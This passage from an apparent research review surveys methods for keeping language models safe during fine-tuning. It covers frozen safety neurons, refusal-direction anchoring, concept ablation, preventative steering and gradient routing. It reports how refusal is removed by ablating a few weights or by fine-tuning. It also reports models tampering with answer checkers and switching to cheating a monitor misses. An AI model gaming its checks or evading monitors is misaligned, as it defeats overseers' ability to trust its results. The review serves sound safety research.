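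They also scored the weights, which they call "neurons", in the same way on ordinary instructions, and left out those that were important for these too. Removing the remaining ones, less than 3% of the model's weights, made it answer over 90% of harmful requests, up from none, while it kept most of its general ability.

They then fine-tuned the model on 10, 50 or 100 harmless examples while freezing the weights with the highest safety scores. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the model answered afterwards.

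| Weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 9.6% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 28.8% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.1% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.3% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that freezing works only when there are ten examples and more than half of the weights are frozen. Even then, the model answered 23% of the requests.

The percentages appear to be shares of the whole model, not of the small safety region. They equal 10, 30, 50 and 70% of 96.1%, the share of Llama 2 7B's weights outside its token embeddings. If this reading is right, even the smallest freeze probably covered most of the region whose removal had destroyed refusal, yet it made no difference. The benefit of the largest freeze may have little to do with which weights were frozen, since a model that can change only a third of its weights probably learns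 less from ten examples. Freezing the same number of randomly chosen weights would have tested this.

Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates alternative pathways around the frozen weights, but they did not look for any. Frozen weights can also stop producing refusal because their input has changed, just as a changed input made GPT-2's toxic neurons less active. To separate these explanations, a researcher could give the frozen weights the activations they received in the original model. If refusal returned, the old mechanism would still work and would only be missing its original input. If it did not, something else in the tuned model would be overriding or bypassing it. To confirm a new pathway, the researcher would have to find changed components that restore refusal when reset to their original values and weaken it when copied into the original model.

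Freezing whole layers has also had mixed results. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier method that freezes the layers most important for safety. When they fine-tuned Llama 2 on harmless data, freezing these layers reduced the success rate of attacks from 61% to 47%, but it also reduced accuracy on the new task from 66% to 60%. When the training data included 100 harmful examples, freezing the layers increased the success rate of attacks from 67% to 76%.

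### Anchoring the refusal direction

Du and colleagues' own method lets the weights change but is meant to keep activations in the same position along the refusal direction. They first measured how far that direction turns by fine-tuning chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B on 6,659 reasoning problems and 10,000 general conversations, and recomputing the difference of means during training. In all three models the direction turned steadily away from the original, with the largest turn in the first pass through the data. The turn grew with depth in the Llama models and was largest in the middle layers of Qwen2. They measured no control directions, so they can't say whether refusal turned more than other concepts.

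To limit the drift, they added a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{l}\sum_{j}\left|\mathbf{r}^{(l)}\cdot\mathbf{x}_{j}^{(l)}-\mathbf{r}^{(l)}\cdot\mathbf{x}_{j,0}^{(l)}\right|\right]$$

Here $\mathbf{r}^{(l)}$ is the original refusal direction at layer $l$, scaled to length one. The vector $\mathbf{x}_{j}^{(l)}$ is the residual stream at token $j$ of a training answer, $\mathbf{x}_{j,0}^{(l)}$ is its value before training, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

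This penalty doesn't directly stop the refusal direction from turning. Suppose harmless requests average (0, 0), harmful ones average (2, 0), and $\mathbf{r}$ is (1, 0). If training moves the harmless average to (0, 3), the penalty is zero because the first coordinate has not changed. But the difference of means changes from (2, 0) to (2, −3), a turn of 56 degrees. The harmful average could also move without any penalty, because harmless training data contain no harmful requests. Du and colleagues therefore tried adding 1,000 safety examples. In practice, the penalty did reduce the measured turn, and the safety examples reduced it further.

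A light penalty throughout training ($\alpha$ of 0.1 or 0.2) made the models safer without noticeably reducing their performance on the task. A strong penalty ($\alpha$ of 1 or 2) made them safer still but limited their improvement on the task. The researchers therefore applied the strong penalty only at the start, for about four passes through the data in the Llama models and sixteen in Qwen2, and then fine-tuned as usual. The table gives the attack success rate, with task accuracy in brackets. An attack counts as successful if the answer contains none of the phrases on a list of refusals.

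| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1% (41.6%) | 5.7% (73.6%) | 18.9% (63.4%) |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.2% (66.0%) | 71.3% (76.6%) | 69.1% (75.0%) |
| Light penalty throughout | 28.8% (66.2%) | 62.7% (76.4%) | 36.3% (74.8%) |
| Strong penalty at the start | 20.5% (66.4%) | 37.9% (77.0%) | 33.5% (75.6%) |
| Strong penalty at the start, with safety examples | 12.9% (67.0%) | 9.2% (76.2%) | 17.6% (76.0%) |

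The safety examples account for part of the last row. On Llama 2 they reduced attack success to 35.3% without any penalty.

Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, protect several refusal directions at each layer instead of one. They keep the model's weights frozen and train small modules that edit its activations. Before training, they find a set of refusal directions in the original model, and they keep this set fixed. If an edit changes an activation from $\mathbf{h}$ to $\tilde{\mathbf{h}}$, and $P$ is the projection onto the space that those directions span, the penalty is

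$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left\|P(\tilde{\mathbf{h}}-\mathbf{h})\right\|^2\right]$$

so edits at right angles to all the refusal directions cost nothing.

Asif and Amiri fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on harmless mathematics, medical questions and general instructions. Attacks succeeded 33 to 40% of the time after ordinary LoRA training and 3.5 to 5.5% of the time after RefusalGuard, which lowered accuracy on the new task by about two percentage points. In a harsher test, they trained the model on ten harmful examples. Attacks then succeeded 69 to 75% of the time with LoRA and at most 2% of the time with RefusalGuard, but accuracy on a mathematics benchmark was 67% with RefusalGuard instead of 76%.

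The low attack rates are hard to reconcile with the harmfulness ratings in the same tables. After harmless fine-tuning with RefusalGuard, at least 94.5% of answers counted as refusals, yet 24 to 28% received the highest or nearly the highest harmfulness rating. Either many answers counted as refusals despite containing harmful material, or one of the measures is unreliable. After LoRA, 39 to 45% of answers were rated that harmful, so RefusalGuard still does better, but by a much smaller margin than in attack rates.

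### Does drift cause the loss of refusal?

Du and colleagues regard drift of the refusal direction as one of the main causes of the loss of safety, because a penalty that reduced the drift also reduced harmful answers. Their early-penalty experiments strengthen the case and suggest that what happens early in training matters most. Most of the improvement survived a long stage of ordinary training with no penalty. Keeping a very light penalty during that stage ($\alpha$ of 0.001 or 0.01) changed attack success by about 3 points or less, sometimes for the worse. The method involves more training in total, but extending ordinary fine-tuning by the same amount made models less safe.

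Asif and Amiri's measurements allow a more direct comparison. Their drift score is one minus the average cosine between the original refusal directions and the new ones, after matching the two sets as closely as possible. A model can reach a given score either by stopping ordinary training early or by training for all 1,000 steps with a penalty:

| Run on Llama-3.1-8B | Drift score | Attack success |
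|---|---|---|
| No penalty, 100 steps | 0.07 | 11% |
| λ = 0.2, 1,000 steps | 0.08 | 9% |
| No penalty, 200 steps | 0.13 | 17% |
| λ = 0.05, 1,000 steps | 0.15 | 17% |
| No penalty, 700 steps | 0.25 | 31% |
| λ = 0.01, 1,000 steps | 0.23 | 27% |
| No penalty, 1,000 steps | 0.31 | 41% |

Models with similar drift had similar attack success, even when one had trained five or ten times as long as the other. Attack success therefore depends on something the penalty controls, not just on the length of training. That could be the angle of the directions, but it could also be how strongly harmful requests activate the original directions. This activation weakened in the same runs, by 32% after 1,000 steps without a penalty, and the change tracked attack success as closely as drift did.

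Neither study seems to have included the most useful control, a penalty of the same strength on random directions. Without it, the benefit might come from keeping the model's activations close to their original values in general. Elcock and colleagues found that penalising departures from the original model's predictions, without reference to a refusal direction, also reduced unintended changes in behaviour. Protecting the refusal direction is evidently not the only way to preserve refusal. An earlier method from Du and colleagues, SWAT, begins by training only the parts of the model whose changes do least damage to safety. On Llama 3, it reduced attack success to 31.4%, compared with 37.9% for anchoring the direction. With safety examples added to both methods, anchoring did slightly better, at 9.2% against 11.0% for SWAT.

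A direction can also turn without the model losing information, as Tsatsos's reused probes showed. Drift could weaken refusal if the later layers, which produce it, still respond to the old direction while harmful requests activate that direction less strongly. A researcher could test this in a fine-tuned model by restoring each request's original activation along the old direction. If the model refused harmful requests again and still answered harmless ones, the drift would be a cause of the lost refusals. If nothing changed, the damage would lie in the later layers.

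### Which weight changes are harmful

*Lost in Refusal* (2026) provides evidence that fine-tuning weakens refusal because of the direction in which it moves the weights, not simply because it disturbs the network. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on harmless instructions, the rate of unsafe Korean answers, as judged by a separate safety classifier, rose by 14.1 percentage points. When they instead made random changes of the same size to the weights, they detected no rise. In another run, fine-tuning on news summarisation made the model better at that task, but the rate still rose by 4.5 points, so safety can decline without general damage to the model.

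*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) found that most of the damage to safety didn't require training data that strongly and directly conflicted with it. The study selected harmless examples whose gradients conflicted least with those of safety training. In one comparison, avoiding the most conflicting examples reduced attack success from 83% to 54%, but even 100 of the least conflicting examples left it above 52% in every condition. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) follows the weights through training and reports that small steps on harmless data together move them in a dangerous direction.

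Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer a theory of how this could happen. Near the original weights $\theta^*$, a change $\Delta\theta$ makes the model worse at a safety skill by about

$$\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^{\top}F\,\Delta\theta$$

where the matrix $F$ (the Fisher information) measures how strongly each direction of change in the weights affects the model's predictions on safety examples. If only $d$ directions out of $n$ matter much, a random change of length one has an average squared component of $d/n$ along them. With 1,000 sensitive directions and 3 billion weights, that is about 3 parts in 10 million, which would explain why random changes seem harmless.

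Fine-tuning isn't random, though. Springer and colleagues prove that it will damage safety under three conditions, which they call the alignment instability condition:

1. Safety is very sensitive to a few directions in the space of weights and insensitive to the rest.
2. The first fine-tuning step is almost at right angles to those sensitive directions.
3. The curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends later steps towards them.

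A model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows how the third condition works. Suppose its safety loss is $\frac12\lambda b^2$, so that only $b$ matters for safety, and its fine-tuning loss is $-a-cab$. Both weights start at zero. The first step changes only $a$, which looks safe. But once $a$ is positive, increasing $b$ also lowers the fine-tuning loss. After a short time $t$, $a$ is about $t$ and $b$ is about $ct^2/2$, so the safety loss is about

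$$\tfrac12\lambda\left(\frac{ct^2}{2}\right)^2=\frac{\lambda c^2t^4}{8}$$

Doubling the training time makes this loss sixteen times larger. Springer and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, the loss grows at least this fast early in training. A developer who checked only the first gradient would not foresee it.

Springer and colleagues' proof doesn't support their claim that this explains why protecting a safety subspace fails. In the example, a developer who froze $b$ throughout training would lose no safety. Such a defence could fail only if the sensitive directions changed during training. Springer and colleagues say that these directions change, but in their theorem the effect is only a minor correction. Wei's experiment, in which refusal disappeared although the highest-scoring weights stayed fixed, is better evidence that protecting a region identified before training isn't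 enough.

Springer and colleagues tested only part of their theory. They confirmed that sensitivity is concentrated in few directions, but they couldn't measure the curvature in the third condition because that requires too much computation. They also scored how far each fine-tuned model had moved along the sensitive directions. When they trained all the weights, this score separated most of the dangerous datasets from the harmless ones, but with LoRA it had no clear relationship to harm. Fine-tuning also didn't always cause damage. After LoRA training on 100 mathematics problems, Llama-3.2-3B scored 1.10 for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.11 before.

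The fourth-power law is also hard to find in Asif and Amiri's data. In unpenalised training, attack success had risen by 4 percentage points at step 100 and by 10 at step 200. That is a 2.5-fold increase, while the law predicts a sixteenfold increase when the number of steps doubles. This isn't a fair test, because the law applies only to early training and describes the model's loss on safety examples, not attack success. Their runs also edited activations instead of changing weights. Nobody has shown that movement along Springer's sensitive weight directions rotates the refusal direction.

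### Spreading refusal to other neurons

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, try to make refusal depend less on any one part of the model. They identify the neurons whose activity differs most between closely matched harmful and harmless requests, then freeze those neurons' weights. They use DPO to train the rest of the model to prefer safe answers, with 1,000 preference pairs and 1,000 harmless examples. During training, they set the frozen neurons to zero in stages, starting with the most important. By the end, all of these neurons are inactive, so any refusal must come from elsewhere in the model. They then restore the neurons.

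In Lo and colleagues' pruning experiment, the concept reappeared in other neurons, a sign that pruning had failed to remove it. Here the researchers deliberately cause the same kind of relocation and then restore the old neurons, so refusal should end up in both its old location and a new one.

To test the result, the researchers searched each trained model again for safety neurons and removed those the model depended on most, in five rounds. In a separate test, they removed the refusal direction from each model's activations. The table gives the average harmfulness of the answers to 313 harmful requests, on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1. For the neuron test, the average is based on the most harmful answer to each request over the five rounds.

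| Model | Neurons removed: original model | Neurons removed: after training | Direction removed: original model | Direction removed: after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.09 |

Refusal survived much better in every model. Ten more rounds of removal raised the neuron scores only to between 0.25 and 0.39. The training had little effect on most tests of general ability, and the models refused at most 4% of a set of harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

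In control experiments on Gemma, the same DPO training with no neurons removed lowered the score from 0.71 to 0.52, and training with random neurons removed lowered it to 0.50. Removing the safety neurons during training lowered it to 0.38 when done all at once and to 0.23 when done gradually. Preference training alone thus accounts for about 40% of the improvement seen with gradual removal, and most of the rest depends on which neurons the researchers removed. This is better evidence for a useful location than Wei's freezing experiment, because it includes a comparison with random neurons.

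It is less clear how widely refusal has spread. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko acknowledge that they don't measure this directly, and that methods for finding safety neurons miss some and include unrelated ones. A low score could mean that many neurons now contribute to refusal, or that the search no longer finds the few that matter. The results for the refusal direction make the second explanation less likely. But when the researchers used a different search method, the score after removal was still 0.44 in Qwen3 and 0.37 in Llama 3.2, so refusal in both models depended substantially on neurons that a search could find.

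Dashtbani and Dmitrienko did not test whether the spread-out refusal survives later fine-tuning, and they exclude deliberately harmful fine-tuning from the threats they consider. A model that still refuses after some neurons are removed may stop refusing after small changes to all of them. A second set of safety neurons helps if only the first fails, but fine-tuning could weaken both together, especially if both rely on the same earlier layers to recognise a harmful request. A direct test would be to fine-tune two models on harmless data, theirs and a copy that had the same DPO training with no neurons removed, and compare how quickly each stops refusing.

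## Blocking or confining a concept during training

The penalties that anchor the refusal direction preserve a behavior the model already has. Developers can also try to keep a model from learning something unwanted during training. Some methods block a concept by altering activations along a direction found beforehand, which makes training less likely to strengthen the concept. Others confine the concept to parameters that developers later delete.

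### Removing a direction or adding it

Fine-tuning on narrow data can teach a model more than its developers intended. In emergent misalignment, for example, a model trained to give bad financial advice also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes the unwanted concept from the residual stream throughout training. If the columns of $V$ are unit vectors at right angles to one another that span the concept's directions, each activation $\mathbf{h}$ becomes

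$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}-VV^{\top}\mathbf{h}$$

Later layers then receive no input along these directions. The projection also removes the gradient along them, so training doesn't push the weights to produce output there.

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) proposed preventative steering, which adds the unwanted direction instead. A persona vector $\mathbf{v}$ is the mean activation over answers that show a trait minus the mean over answers that show its opposite. Developers add $\epsilon\mathbf{v}$ to the activation $\mathbf{h}$ at one layer during fine-tuning and stop when training ends.

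Suppose a model's activation along the trait direction is 1 and would have to be 3 to fit the training data. Ordinary training raises it by 2, and the model acquires the trait. If developers add 2 to the activation during training, the weights don't need to change. If they add 4, the total is 5, so training lowers the model's own activation to −1 to bring the total back down to 3. Under CAFT, later layers receive 0 along this direction regardless of the model's own activation, so training can only use other directions to fit the data.

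In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) observed this kind of overshoot in Qwen2.5-7B. They fine-tuned the chat model on malicious advice and had another model score its answers for "evil" from 0 to 100. The score was 91.7 without steering, 63.3 with $\epsilon=1$, 33.3 with $\epsilon=2$ and 2.8 with $\epsilon=9$. At $\epsilon=2$, the vector made the training data harder to predict, so it supplied more of the trait than fitting the data required. After that training, the model's own activations were further from the trait than the original model's.

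A random vector of the same length left 98% of the trait, so the choice of direction mattered. But steering also affected harmless learning. When all the malicious answers were in capital letters, ordinary training made 99.4% of the model's output uppercase, and steering with $\epsilon=2$ reduced this to 50.8%. Stronger steering blocked both the malice and the capitals.

Persona vectors can also change behaviour that nobody meant to alter. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three chat models on answers containing made-up facts while adding a hallucination vector. In Qwen2.5-7B, the strongest steering left the hallucination score at 77% but reduced the success rate of harmful requests from 72% to 4%. Fine-tuning on these data seems to have weakened refusal, and the steering may have counteracted that. With a sycophancy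 vector, the success rate in Llama-3.1-8B rose from 8.2% to 11.9%. A developer who checked only the trait and general ability would have missed both changes, though each result comes from a single run.

*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared CAFT with preventative steering in nine setups, using models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. In each setup, the training data showed one trait to keep, such as answering in French, and one to avoid, such as emergent misalignment. On average, preventative steering was among the best of the established methods and CAFT was not. The paper's own method, which trains the model with a frozen add-on that carries the unwanted trait and then removes the add-on, did better still. The confidence intervals are too wide for a firm ranking.

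### Whether the trait forms along another direction

These comparisons measure how often a model's answers show the trait, but they don't establish whether the model learned part of the trait along an unblocked direction.

An experiment by Grant and colleagues suggests that a model might learn a trait through another direction when the original one is blocked. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on the malicious answers without adding a vector, but removed the part of the gradient along the persona vector at every layer. After one pass through the data, the evil score was 89.6, compared with 90.0 after ordinary training. The model evidently didn't need a direct training signal along that vector to learn the trait. This doesn't prove that the trait used another direction, because changes in earlier layers can indirectly alter activations along the vector. It also isn't a full test of CAFT, which also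 removes the direction from the activations passed to later layers.

The closest check comes from a related method that penalises chosen features. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to give bad financial advice, which raised misaligned answers to unrelated prompts from 0% to 40%. They then searched a sparse autoencoder's dictionary at layer 20 for features that could cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the tuned one. They chose 20 features and retrained the original model with the loss

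$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k \max\left(0,\;s_k(z_k-z_{k,0})\right)^2\right]$$

Here $z_k$ is a feature's activation, $z_{k,0}$ is its activation in the original model, and $s_k$ is +1 or −1 depending on which way the feature moves in misaligned models. The penalty therefore applies only to changes towards misalignment.

After one pass through the data, a strong penalty reduced misaligned answers to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were incoherent. Freezing the layers after layer 20 gave a similar reduction with almost no extra incoherence. The model still learned to give bad financial advice, so the penalty hadn't simply stopped it from learning.

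With more passes through the data, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. Ustaomeroglu and Qu ran several tests to find out how:

- They froze all the layers after layer 20. Misalignment still returned, so it didn't depend on changes in those layers.
- They replaced the layer-20 activations with the original model's while the tuned model wrote its answers. This eliminated the misalignment, so its source was at or before layer 20.
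- They repeated the search for features and found new ones at layer 20 that could control misalignment. When they penalised both sets in a new run, misalignment stayed lower.

Earlier layers most likely learned to represent misalignment along directions outside the blocked set. The original 20 features may instead have changed function, but Ustaomeroglu and Qu consider this less likely because the dictionary still reconstructed the activations well. That is weak evidence, since Galichin and colleagues found that a dictionary can keep describing a model's activations while fine-tuning changes when its features are active. In either case, training that rewards internal measurements showing no sign of a trait can change the measurements without removing the trait.

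### Sending updates to parameters that developers will delete

In gradient routing, researchers decide where a concept will go before the model learns it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, remove a subject from a language model in three steps:

1. They add extra neurons to some layers.
2. They train the model from scratch. On chosen tokens in the unwanted texts, they reduce or stop updates to the original parts of those layers, so that mainly the extra neurons learn.
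3. They delete the extra neurons and briefly train the model on other text to repair the damage.

Gradient routing is most useful when some labels are missing, since a developer with perfect labels could just leave the unwanted texts out. In a model with 28 million parameters trained on children's stories, it removed more knowledge of forest stories than filtering did when only some of those stories had labels. The researchers attribute this to absorption, in which training on labelled stories creates useful features in the extra neurons. The model then uses those features for unlabelled stories too, which reduces the need to learn the same thing elsewhere. However, the method also made the model worse at other stories.

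Separation was harder in a model with 700 million parameters. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "RNA", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the model's loss by 1.69 on virology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the rest of the network had also come to depend on them. The virology knowledge was still partly confined, because after the repair and brief retraining on two virology texts, the loss remained 0.18 above its original level on virology texts but only 0.03 above on ordinary text.

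Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, developed a variant called selective gradient masking. They reserve some neurons and attention heads in every layer and treat each example according to its label:

| Training example | Forward pass | Parameters that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | uses the whole network | only the reserved ones |
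| Labelled as wanted | sets the reserved parameters to zero | only the others |
| Unlabelled | uses the whole network | all |

The original method blocks gradients as they pass through activations, which also distorts the updates to earlier layers. Selective masking calculates all the gradients normally, then discards the updates to parameters that shouldn't change. Training on wanted examples with the reserved parameters switched off prepares the rest of the network to work without them. After training, the reserved parameters are permanently set to zero.

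To measure leakage into the rest of the network, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. They left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on the English stories and only 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was therefore

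$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.7\%$$

Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled, and was higher in smaller models. Filtering has a leakage of 100% by this definition, because the model learns normally from every text the filter misses.

They tested relearning in a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. The table shows how much biology text each model needed before it predicted biology as well as a model trained normally on everything.

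| How biology was removed | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| RMU, an unlearning method, after training | 13 million |
| Leaving out biology articles | 85 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |
| Leaving out biology, medicine, chemistry and earth science | 92 million |

The filtered models never saw the biology articles, so they serve as controls for learning the material from scratch. The masked model took at least as long to relearn it, which suggests that little usable knowledge remained. Part of its resistance to relearning may reflect slightly weaker general ability. The later stages of its relearning matched those of a weakly filtered model whose training was stopped early enough to give it the same general loss. Masking also needs about 5 to 6% more computation to reach the same general performance.

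Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended gradient routing to models with up to 5 billion parameters. They gave each sensitive subject its own small module, so a developer can train one model and switch off different subjects for different users. In a model with 800 million parameters, the subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. After fine-tuning on about half a million tokens of a removed subject, this model recovered about as little of it as a model trained on filtered data, and much less than a model that had been through unlearning. The researchers deliberately left confinement incomplete in this model by letting half of the batches on sensitive subjects also update the rest of the network. This helps the model use a subject when its module is on, but leaves more knowledge behind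 when the module is off.

*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) reports that confining an unwanted subject with selective gradient masking also makes its representations less entangled with those of other subjects.

### Found and created locations

Blocking relies on a location that researchers found, usually before the training began. If training can build the concept elsewhere, the block becomes less effective. Confining assigns the concept to reserved parameters and enforces this at each training step, so the location can't go out of date in the same way. It depends instead on having labels for enough of the relevant data, and on the model also storing what it learns from unlabelled examples mostly in those parameters.

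The evidence for absorption is mixed. Shilov and colleagues found that Spanish text produced relatively larger updates in the reserved parameters even when they turned the masking off. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) saw no strong separation of this kind in small reinforcement-learning tasks.

Their method still worked well on Qwen3-8B, which they trained on arithmetic puzzles that it could solve honestly or by tampering with the code that checked its answers. A monitor detected only one kind of tampering. When they penalised what it flagged, the model switched to an undetected kind in about 26% of attempts. They then removed the penalty and let flagged attempts update only a disposable set of neurons. The full model cheated in up to 38% of attempts, but it almost never cheated after they deleted those neurons. Preventative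 steering reduced cheating in the same test without eliminating it. The undetected kinds of cheating never became common when they trained with the disposable neurons, so this experiment couldn't show whether those neurons would have absorbed them.

In another experiment, Ward and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on programming sessions, half of which contained cheating. When prompted to cheat, the finished model never did, while a model trained only on honest sessions cheated on about 30% of tasks. Confinement alone should have made the two models similar, so the remaining weights must also have moved away from cheating, perhaps for the same reason that strong preventative steering overshoots. The result comes from one training run and 99 test tasks.

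Most existing models have already learned the knowledge that developers might want to confine. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) therefore find where a mixture-of-experts model processes hazardous texts and create a separate place for the hazardous knowledge. They copy the eight experts in each layer that the model uses most for hazardous texts relative to general text. They then train the copies on hazardous texts and the original experts on general text, so that the originals gradually lose the hazardous knowledge.

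Deleting the copies left much of the knowledge in the model. In a model called Intern-S2, it reduced accuracy on questions about hazardous biology from 79.4% to 64.3%, where guessing would give 25%. Deleting random experts had almost no effect, so the copies did hold some of the knowledge. But most of the total drop came from applying RMU to the remaining parameters, which lowered accuracy to 29.6%.

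The researchers then fine-tuned their models on 250 million tokens of general instructions. In Qwen3.5, accuracy on the biology questions rose from 32.4% to 42.8% with their method and from 44.1% to 78.3% with RMU alone. In Intern-S2, it rose from 29.6% to 55.0% with their method. The comparison gives their method an advantage, because they kept the copied experts attached during fine-tuning and deleted them afterwards. The copies could absorb updates related to biology, while the model treated only with RMU had no copies. A developer could use the same procedure before releasing a model, but the result doesn't show how well the released version, which lacks the copied experts, would resist fine-tuning by its users.
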